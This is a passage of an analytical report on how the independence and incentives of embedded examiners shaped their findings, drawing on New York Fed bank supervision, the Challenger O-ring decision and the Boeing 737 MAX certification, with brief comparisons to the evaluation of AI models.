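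None of the studies described here covers AI evaluators, and their methods would be hard to transfer. A patent examiner decides hundreds of applications under her own name, while AI evaluations are written by teams and the number of major models to test each year is limited. AI evaluations also have no later measure of accuracy comparable to the corrections at Moody's. A government could create one by having a second team recheck the same version of a model, as the engineering colleges did with factories in Gujarat. It would also have to keep the first team's drafts and a record of who added or removed each finding.

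## Bank examiners stationed inside the banks

Bank supervisors can grow close to a bank without taking a job there. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners have worked in the banks' own offices. The AI developer Anthropic has compared its plan for embedded evaluators to this arrangement. A resident examiner reads internal risk reports, attends meetings, questions executives and asks for documents. The bank does not choose her or set her pay, so she is free of the conflict that distorted audits in Gujarat, although fees from banks fund some of the agencies. But she depends on the bank's staff for information and needs her superiors' agreement to put anything in writing.

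### How a remark becomes a finding

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve (Fed) works through twelve regional Reserve Banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines many state-chartered banks.

An examiner who notices a weakness records it in her working papers and discusses it with her team. Specialists and managers then decide how serious it is. They may drop it, pass it on as an informal observation, or write it up as a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). The bank's directors have to see an MRA and the bank has to correct the problem, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The Fed also has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). If the bank does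 nothing, the agency can take enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order. Findings also affect the bank's supervisory rating, which the Fed generally renews every 12 to 18 months for banks in satisfactory condition, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

The ratings are confidential, and so is nearly everything else an examiner writes about a bank. An examiner therefore usually challenges a bank by getting a finding to its directors. Outsiders learn of the challenge only if the bank fails, the agency takes public action, or somebody leaks or sues.

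### Deference and consensus at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a former Columbia Business School professor, to study how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim could ask anyone any question, and he expected the report to stay internal, so he had no reason to soften it. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) describes the 27-page report as a portrait of a culture ruled by groupthink.

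Beim's report, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, said that examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process". It also criticised their "excessive deference" and their reluctance to press banks to change. Examiners have a practical reason to defer, because they can demand any document but must first know that it exists, and a friendly manager may tell them. That friendliness is more valuable under continuous monitoring, which Beim himself had advised the New York Fed in 1997 to adopt in place of a single year-end examination.

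Employees deferred to their superiors as well as to the banks. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* quotes Beim as saying that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down". Managers wanted consensus, and each layer of review could weaken a finding. For example, if five people must all agree to keep a finding, and each independently agrees 80% of the time, only about a third of findings survive (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even though none of the five is especially timid.

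Beim's evidence fits both career incentives and professional norms. Being hammered down threatens a career. The belief that a good examiner avoids confrontation is a professional norm, and someone could hold it without fearing her boss. Beim interviewed staff after a crisis that had embarrassed everyone involved, which may have made them readier to blame the culture. But the interviews were confidential, so staff had little to gain from a show of regret.

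### Carmen Segarra and the missing policy

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked at several large banks, joined the New York Fed as a senior examiner on 31 October 2011. Her supervisor, Johnathon Kim, assigned her to examine Goldman Sachs's conflict-of-interest policy and its role in several contentious deals, according to the district court's opinion in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014). In one of them, Goldman had advised an energy company, El Paso, on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning about 19% of Kinder Morgan.

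Segarra compared Goldman's documents with SR 08-8, a 2008 supervisory letter in which the Fed told large, complex banks to manage compliance risks across the whole firm. She concluded that Goldman had only a patchwork of policies that fell short of the Fed's requirements, as ProPublica's *NY Fed Fired Examiner Who Took on Goldman* reports. At a meeting in March 2012, a group of other examiners agreed that Goldman's procedures were inadequate, according to Truthdig's *Regulator Says She Was Fired for Not Covering Up Goldman Sachs’ Conflicts*.

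Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, thought the bank had a viable policy on conflicts of interest. He pointed to its code of conduct, which had a section on the subject. Segarra did not accept that this amounted to a firm-wide policy. *The Federal Reserve and Goldman Sachs* (Hernandez, Parmar and Mead, 2015), a case study for business students, presents this disagreement as central to the dispute. Even if they agreed on what the code said, Silva and Segarra disagreed about what an examiner should count as a policy.

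The New York Fed dismissed Segarra on 23 May 2012, less than seven months after she started. She sued in 2013, alleging that Silva, Kim and a third colleague had obstructed her examination and pressed her to change her findings, according to Midpage's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015). The New York Fed asked the court to remove parts of her complaint from public access, saying they contained confidential supervisory information. It said it had dismissed her purely for her performance. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, with firm-wide policies.

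Segarra had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, Silva describes a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". After the team had questioned Goldman about it, an examiner worried that the bank might take their curiosity as criticism and disclose less in future. In other excerpts, Kim tells Segarra that the problem is how colleagues perceive her rather than what she knows, and Silva urges her to drop the view that Goldman had no policy.

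The recordings support Beim's description of how examiners behaved. They are weaker evidence about why Segarra lost her job, since she decided what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. Enron asked for Carl Bass's removal, but the published excerpts do not show Goldman asking for Segarra's. The pressure they document came from her own employer. A finding can hurt an examiner's career even when the examined firm has no say in personnel decisions, and colleagues who watched Segarra leave may have drawn that lesson whatever the reason.

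Dudley told the Senate in November 2014 that an "Operating Committee", which included senior Fed officials, had meanwhile reviewed and overturned Segarra's finding, according to ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*. He presented the committee as part of an effort to raise standards by comparing banks with one another. That is a reasonable basis for a review, because a team that knows only one bank can't tell whether its policies are unusually poor. But examiners stationed at several of the largest banks had endorsed her conclusion, as Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman* points out, so comparing Goldman with other banks did not obviously count against her.

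The courts never decided who was right about Goldman or why the New York Fed dismissed her. The law she relied on protects employees who report a possible violation of a law or regulation. Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case in April 2014 because SR 08-8 was advisory, so a bank could fall short of it without violating a law or regulation. The appeals court rejected her suit in 2015, and Law360's *2nd Circ. Nixes Fed Whistleblower Suit Over Goldman Report* notes that she had failed to show that the three colleagues were liable.

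The letter was authoritative enough for Segarra to base a finding on, but too informal to protect her after she did. Professional norms explain the original disagreement well, since a compliance lawyer from the private sector could easily have a stricter idea of what counts as a policy than a career central banker. Career incentives explain why another examiner might not press the same point.

### The same banks under state and federal examiners

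The Segarra dispute involved one bank and one examiner. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors across many state-chartered American banks. The law requires these supervisors to take turns examining each bank at fixed intervals, so neither the bank nor the agencies can choose a friendlier examiner for a bad year.

Both kinds of supervisor use the same rating scale, called CAMELS after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. The comparison is

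federal toughness = average federal rating − average state rating, for the same bank

A positive result means federal examiners are harsher. A bank's real condition also changes over time, but there is no reason for it to get worse whenever a federal team is due, so a consistent gap must come from the examiners.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more. Under federal supervision, the same banks reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their risks and earned less on their assets. Banks also failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, although this could reflect other differences between the states' economies.

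In their 2012 working paper, *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues argued that capture by the industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the gap. But in the published article, they attributed it to the greater weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for self-interest as a cause, including the hope of a job in banking. A state official who spares a struggling local lender may sincerely think that protecting local borrowers is part of her job. She may also work for a governor who thinks so, and researchers cannot tell from the ratings whether her own view or the governor's influenced her.

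State regulators objected to the study. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, William Haraf, then California's banking commissioner, complained that two of the four economists worked for the Fed system and had not consulted the states. Amit Seru, one of the other two, replied that the research required colleagues with access to the confidential ratings. The rotation protects the main comparison, of which regulators were harsher, from most forms of bias, but it does not show which regulators were right.

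### Silicon Valley Bank

Federal examiners can also be slow. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

In April 2023 the Fed published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They had issued many findings on other subjects, and the bank had 31 open when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement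 agreement, which they had not completed when the bank collapsed.

The interest-rate problem stalled for years at classification, while many other problems were classified but then stalled at enforcement. Barr's review linked this partly to a shift in supervisory culture after Congress loosened banking rules in 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. The review found no written policy that required this.

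A second review, by the consulting firm Starling Advisory Group, gives a different explanation. Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, presented its first findings in September 2026, but the Fed has not released the full report. Supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). They did not act promptly, partly because of a long-standing "culture of risk aversion" and partly because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Some staff thought it was safer for them personally to do nothing unless they were certain, according to Dünya's *Fed Başkan Yardımcısından SBV itirafı*, a Turkish report of the speech.

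In this account, the examiner's career incentives don't come from the bank or a future employer. An examiner who criticises a healthy bank is personally blamed for the mistake, while one who waits shares the blame with everyone else who waited. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration had the opposite fear, of approving a harmful drug.

Bowman said the delays did not result from the 2018 changes or from any directive by Randal Quarles, the vice chair who oversaw them and left that post in October 2021. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the review as an attempt to "rewrite history" and had earlier questioned Starling's connections to Quarles. Bowman also has a stake in the result, because she was already changing supervision in ways the findings support. The two reviews attribute the caution to different causes, but both found that examiners wanted more proof than the situation allowed.

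### Narrowing what counts as a finding

Since October 2025, the agencies have been changing the definition of a finding. In a memo that month, the Fed told examiners not to become distracted by "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" (Fortune, 2025). The OCC and FDIC proposed a binding rule at about the same time and finalised it on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Fed did not join them but has adopted comparable standards as guidance, which it revised in April and September 2026. The thresholds shown here come from the April revision, set out by its heads of supervision, Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*.

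| Examiner's response | OCC and FDIC test | Fed test | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness below the level of an MRA | The same | Nothing |
| MRA | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm | A significant probability of significant financial harm | Correct it |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that is likely to cause material financial harm | An "abnormal probability of abnormal harm" | Comply with the order |

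Examiners can also act on harm that has already happened. Under the OCC and FDIC rule, they can issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law, though the agencies intend this only for substantive violations. The agencies refused to set numerical thresholds for "likely" or "material" and left both to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning".

Supporters argue that trivial findings crowd out important ones. Bowman has cited MRAs about documentation gaps, committee attendance and minor breaches of internal limits, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). The case of Silicon Valley Bank somewhat supports this argument, since its managers had 31 findings to deal with and the one about interest rates came late. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* welcomes the rule as a check on examiner overreach but cautions that its success depends on how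 the agencies implement it.

Critics who wrote to the OCC and FDIC argued that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that by the time harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent. The agencies replied, without giving data, that the first claim did not match their experience. They answered the second better, pointing out that an MRA requires a lower probability of harm than enforcement does. They also argued that their standard could have caught the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022.

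That is probably right about 2022, when the Fed was already raising rates. It is less convincing about 2020 and 2021, when examiners had noticed the weakness and a bank could have called a sharp rise in rates speculative. Silicon Valley Bank had broken its own interest-rate risk limits on and off since 2017, and an examiner would have had to decide whether those breaches counted as minor. But the Fed's test for significant harm includes losses that would leave a bank short of capital if it valued its assets at market prices. By the end of 2022, the bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, compared with equity of about $16 billion.

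Whether a loss is material also depends on the size of the bank, much as Andersen's judgement of Enron's errors depended on which profit figure it used. A $50 million loss is 10% of capital for a bank with $500 million in capital, but only 0.05% for one with $100 billion. The OCC and FDIC responded by lowering the threshold for riskier and more complex institutions. They also dropped a plan to apply the new definition of unsafe practices to individual bankers, because one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank.

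Segarra's finding that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy would have been unlikely to become an MRA under the Fed's present guidance. Even with complete job security, she would have had to connect the lack of a policy to a significant probability of significant financial harm. Otherwise she could only have offered an observation, which Goldman could have ignored. Her argument with Silva about the meaning of "policy" would hardly have mattered.

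The Fed now also tells examiners that they should normally rely on a bank's internal audit to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, and should close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. This avoids duplicated work, but unless the internal auditors are reliable, it removes a check similar to the backchecks that kept auditors honest in Gujarat.

This is almost entirely a change of standards, because examiners still work for the same agencies and mostly face the same future employers. Bowman's plan to reorganise the Fed's supervision into five regions leaves examiners with their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). Some career incentives have changed, however. The Fed's Board planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30%, and the Fed now encourages banks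 to tell senior supervisors about failures to follow the new principles, so an examiner who stretches the definition of a finding may have more to fear than before. But the Fed has also introduced monthly reports that let examiners take concerns straight to senior supervisors without fear of reprisal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*.

The early results are what the professional-norms account predicts. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that Fed supervisors closed or downgraded "a number of" existing findings to match the new principles, and that large banks' ratings rose. But the Fed had also made it easier for a bank to count as well managed, over Barr's dissent, so the higher ratings don't necessarily mean that banks are safer. The closed findings also don't show what examiners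 now believe, because their superiors had told them to apply the new standard.

Observations could be more informative. If examiners still notice as many weak procedures as before, observations should increase as MRAs fall. If both fall, examiners may have stopped looking for problems they can no longer make a bank fix. The FDIC is extending the approach to consumer protection, starting with examinations for which it requests information in January 2027 or later. Among other changes, it will raise the threshold for a high-severity violation from more than $10,000 in total repayments to customers to more than $50,000, according to National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026). A violation requiring $30,000 in repayments will then fall below the threshold, whoever examines the bank.

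## Engineers judging risk: the Challenger launch and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the banking agencies, which wrote down their thresholds before applying them, engineers in the American space shuttle program raised the level of damage they would accept from flight to flight, as missions landed safely with more damage than expected. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to a failed joint in the right booster rocket.

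Before each flight, Morton Thiokol certified in writing that the boosters it built were ready. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was Thiokol's customer, reviewed that claim and passed it up to the officials who decided whether to launch. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that their own product was unsafe and Marshall's managers disputed this, a reversal of their usual positions.

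### The conference call

Each booster was made of steel segments, and each joint between them was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second meant as a backup. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

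The forecast for launch time was 26°F, and the coldest seals on any earlier flight had been 53°F. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended by telephone that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that Thiokol's data did not change the case for flying.

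Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended a launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

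The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. Mulloy spoke to one of them that night about the weather in the booster recovery area but did not mention the seals. He testified that Marshall had settled the matter at its own level and that no launch rule had been broken. The launch director said he would have stopped the countdown if he had known.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". Its report also describes NASA straining to keep its schedule, with 15 flights planned for 1986 after nine in 1985. Witnesses remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April to launch. Mulloy said the words were taken out of context and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule invented on the eve of a flight.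 Mason said the remarks made little difference to him.

On this evidence, Challenger looks much like Andersen's audit of Enron. In both cases, specialists objected, the people responsible for the customer overruled them, and the objection never reached those who could have acted on it. Hardy's statement strengthens the commercial explanation, because it means Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice.

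### How burned seals became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with roughly that explanation. She was collecting cases of organisational misconduct and chose three apparent rule violations at NASA. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts discovering in the thirteenth month of her research that all three had followed NASA's rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that the launch was a mistake made by people who conformed to their engineering culture.

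One of Vaughan's examples is the "launch constraint" that Marshall placed on the boosters in 1985 because of seal damage. Mulloy waived it before every later flight, and members of the commission thought he had ignored a ban. Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document showing that engineers had done the review and accepted an exception. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because a NASA procedure required engineers to state whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

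She calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw something the design did not allow for and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that it was tolerable and flew again. The safe return then became a precedent for the next decision. The commission's own history of the joint shows the sequence clearly:

| When | What engineers learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
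| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol expected no serious trouble; some Marshall engineers wanted a redesign |
| November 1981 | Hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a main seal, though designers had expected no damage at all | The next top-level flight review did not hear of it |
| 1982 | The backup seal might not work once the joint had opened | NASA stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
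| February 1984 | Gas burned two more main seals | Marshall accepted the risk: it predicted at most 0.090 inches of damage, and a seal with 0.095 inches missing had held in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far, soot got past main seals | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the main seal lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup was damaged | Marshall imposed the launch constraint, then waived it |

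The margin accepted in 1984 was about 5%, for a kind of damage that was not supposed to occur. Yet each decision came with a calculation, and the engineers who later opposed the launch had prepared many of the charts. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's view that engineers and managers had together defined the situation so that they could carry on.

Once NASA regarded burned seals as normal, its reporting system stopped recording them. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, testified that the booster project had not considered the seal erosion an anomaly and so had not logged it. On launch morning, the crew inspecting the pad for ice measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster. They didn't report it because no launch rule covered the booster's surface temperature.

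Vaughan gives two further reasons why nobody intervened. Engineers learn in training and at work to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety, so the pressure seemed ordinary to them. Information also shrank as it moved up, from thick packets and day-long arguments at the lowest review to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and outside safety staff depended on the engineers to tell them what was serious.

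### What the engineers could prove

During the call, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". According to Vaughan, this lost him the argument because NASA's reviewers expected numbers and regarded his reading of soot in photographs as opinion.

He did have some data from 1985, when Thiokol had squeezed seals between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the seals stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F they lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F they had not regained it when the test ended after ten minutes. But Mulloy could cite two tests in which a seal had worked at 30°F, although in a test rig rather than a real joint. Thiokol's flight record also seemed ambiguous, since one of the warmest flights, at 75°F, had come back with soot behind its seals.

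The managers compared only flights that had suffered heat damage to the joints between booster segments, and among those the damage showed no obvious pattern with temperature between 53°F and 75°F. The commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The boosters from one of those twenty flights sank, which leaves 23 flights that anyone could inspect, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the damaged seven is about 1 in 253. However, all four came after NASA raised the air pressure it used to test the joints, and the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty and probably caused damage itself. But six of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure had damage, and the chance that those six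 would include all four of the coldest is still only 1 in 91.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, which estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature at launch. They had to extrapolate far below the temperature of the coldest previous flight, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. But anyone who plotted all the earlier flights could have seen before the launch that the risk rose as the temperature fell. The design critic Edward Tufte later blamed the engineers for not drawing that chart. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and the data they had the night before the launch.

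The quality of the data mattered so much because the decision depended on which side had to prove its case. Before a flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund testified that Thiokol's managers instead ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. He said he noticed the reversal only several days later. The question of who bears the burden of proof when evidence is limited also came up when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research.

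The standards left room for argument too. The motor was supposed to be qualified for 40°F to 90°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, thought this range applied to every part of the motor, which would have ruled out a launch at 26°F. Mulloy said it applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, since a huge mass of fuel stays warm for hours in any weather. He was surely right about the engineering, but there was no violation to report under Mulloy's interpretation.

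### Was it really a mistake?

Vaughan's critics accept much of her history but think she excuses the managers too readily. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, objected that explaining such events by culture neglects power. The engineers and managers on the call had trained in the same profession and were looking at the same charts. A shared culture does not explain well why those responsible for the customer ended up on one side and the most insistent engineers on the other.

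The documents also contain stronger warnings than Vaughan suggests. She says the commission misquoted a 1977 report by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling the design unacceptable when he had called making "no change" unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the joint quotes him correctly. It also cites a 1979 memo, which Ray wrote for his superior's signature, that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan treats the word "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo by Boisjoly as a routine label from NASA's ranking of failures. But the memo also mentions loss of human life and his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as a formality.

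The commission found that Marshall had not told the programme's managers about launch constraints, although NASA's procedures required it to. Seven weeks before the launch, Thiokol asked to close the seal problem while it was still looking for a solution. When asked why, the engineer who had drafted the request said, "Because I was asked to do it."

Vaughan's defenders can point to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle on many flights, and NASA had come to accept it, much as it had accepted the burned seals. Vaughan notes that the shuttle's programme manager said "We were comfortable with it". Because the pattern recurred under different managers, it is harder to blame a few individuals. But Columbia is not fully independent support for her theory, because she joined the investigation and wrote a chapter of its report, as she describes in *NASA Revisited*.

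Self-interest and belief are difficult to separate here, because how much a manager expected to lose by launching depended on how risky he thought the launch was. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Suppose a delay causes a manager 1 unit of trouble and a disaster causes 1,000. Launching would then bring him 10 units on average by the engineers' estimate, so he should wait, but only 0.01 by the managers' estimate, so he should launch. Years of accepting damage had produced the low estimate, and with the risk judged that small, schedule pressure was enough to favor launching.

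From 1981 to 1985, NASA's main failure was in how it classified problems, not in noticing them. Professional norms explain this better than career incentives do, since the engineers who worried most had helped to approve the flights. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers judged the cold a reason not to fly and told NASA on a call. The failure that night was in reporting, first when their managers withdrew the objection and again when Marshall kept it from the launch officials. Incentives are a stronger explanation for that night, though they concern Thiokol's contract more directly than anyone's salary. Both norms and incentives contributed to the engineers' silence at the end of the call. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, sincerely believed that managers had the right to decide.

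### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Some Boeing engineers check the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new aircraft design but has never had enough staff to examine every drawing and test, so since the 1950s it has let manufacturers' employees approve parts of the work. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. In 2009 it moved Boeing to a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which Boeing chose the engineers and they reported through Boeing managers.

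For each part of a new aircraft, Boeing writes a plan showing how the part will meet the rules. The FAA agrees to the plan and decides whether to review the results itself or delegate the review. If it delegates, an engineer paid by Boeing judges on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

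The first member of the MAX family, the twelfth variant of the 737, received its certificate on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives the death tolls as 189 and 157.

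### A fault rated "major"

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

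How closely anyone checks such a system depends on how bad its failure would be. The rules use three main grades:

- **Major.** The failure cuts safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload. It should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours.
- **Hazardous.** The failure greatly reduces the crew's ability to cope or seriously injures a few people. The limit is once in 10 million hours.
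- **Catastrophic.** The failure would probably destroy the aircraft. The limit is once in a billion hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it.

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so dependence on one sensor did not count as a defect. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement as a familiar fault and switch off the motor that drives the tail surface. Official guidance allowed them about four seconds. The logic can be written as

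chance of losing the aircraft = chance of a false activation × chance that the crew reacts too late

If every crew reacts in time, a fault once in 100,000 hours is tolerable. If one crew in 100 reacts too late, the fault causes a catastrophic failure once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the allowed rate. The 1 in 100 is invented, but it shows how much the risk estimate depended on the assumption about pilots.

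Boeing had evidence against that assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this and that no rule had required it to. When a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the company answered that the design met the standard for its grade.

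The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the warnings that would accompany a faulty sensor. On the Lion Air flight, the control column shook and the instruments disagreed while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crash. Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day, so the assumption that pilots could handle it had some basis, but it was far too weak to serve as the main protection.

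FAA specialists had little chance to question MCAS. Boeing presented it as a small addition to an existing system, and the inspector general found that the FAA did not examine it in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Simulator training would have cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

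### Pressure on the people who checked

Plenty of evidence shows that the examiners felt pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated engineers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities also found signs of undue pressure on delegated engineers in the MAX programme. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the House report's claim that schedule pressure on the programme was "visible to all Boeing employees", and notes that Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

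FAA staff had similar complaints about their own agency. In a survey conducted after the crashes, many safety employees said senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. The House committee described two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. One concerned lightning protection on the 787. In the other, specialists feared that fragments from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. They reported this as a breach of the rules, but their managers allowed the design.

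The safety review of MCAS failed in a different way. No survey or e-mail has yet shown that a delegated engineer thought the system dangerous and kept quiet to protect their job. Some delegated engineers knew that a test pilot had reacted slowly, but they followed the accepted method, which assumed that pilots would react in time and did not require a second sensor for a hazard classed as "major". Boeing's review failed because engineers misclassified the hazard. The FAA failed to notice the problem because Boeing had withheld information and the agency had delegated most of the work.

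Professional norms therefore explain the delegated engineers' conduct on MCAS better than fear for their careers does, while career incentives better explain how the rudder cables were handled. But Boeing's commercial interests helped to decide which question the engineers faced, because the company steered MCAS towards the less demanding review by describing it as a minor change. The delegated engineer who agreed to that description in 2013 may have thought it accurate. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, which the House committee took as proof that the rules needed fixing.

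After the first crash, the FAA classed MCAS as unsafe and told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying, apparently trusting the reminder and the coming software change, and a second aircraft crashed three months later.

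### The 2020 law and later reviews

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed several of its terms:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
- Supervisors may not interfere with those employees, who can speak directly to FAA staff. The FAA can impose fines for breaches.
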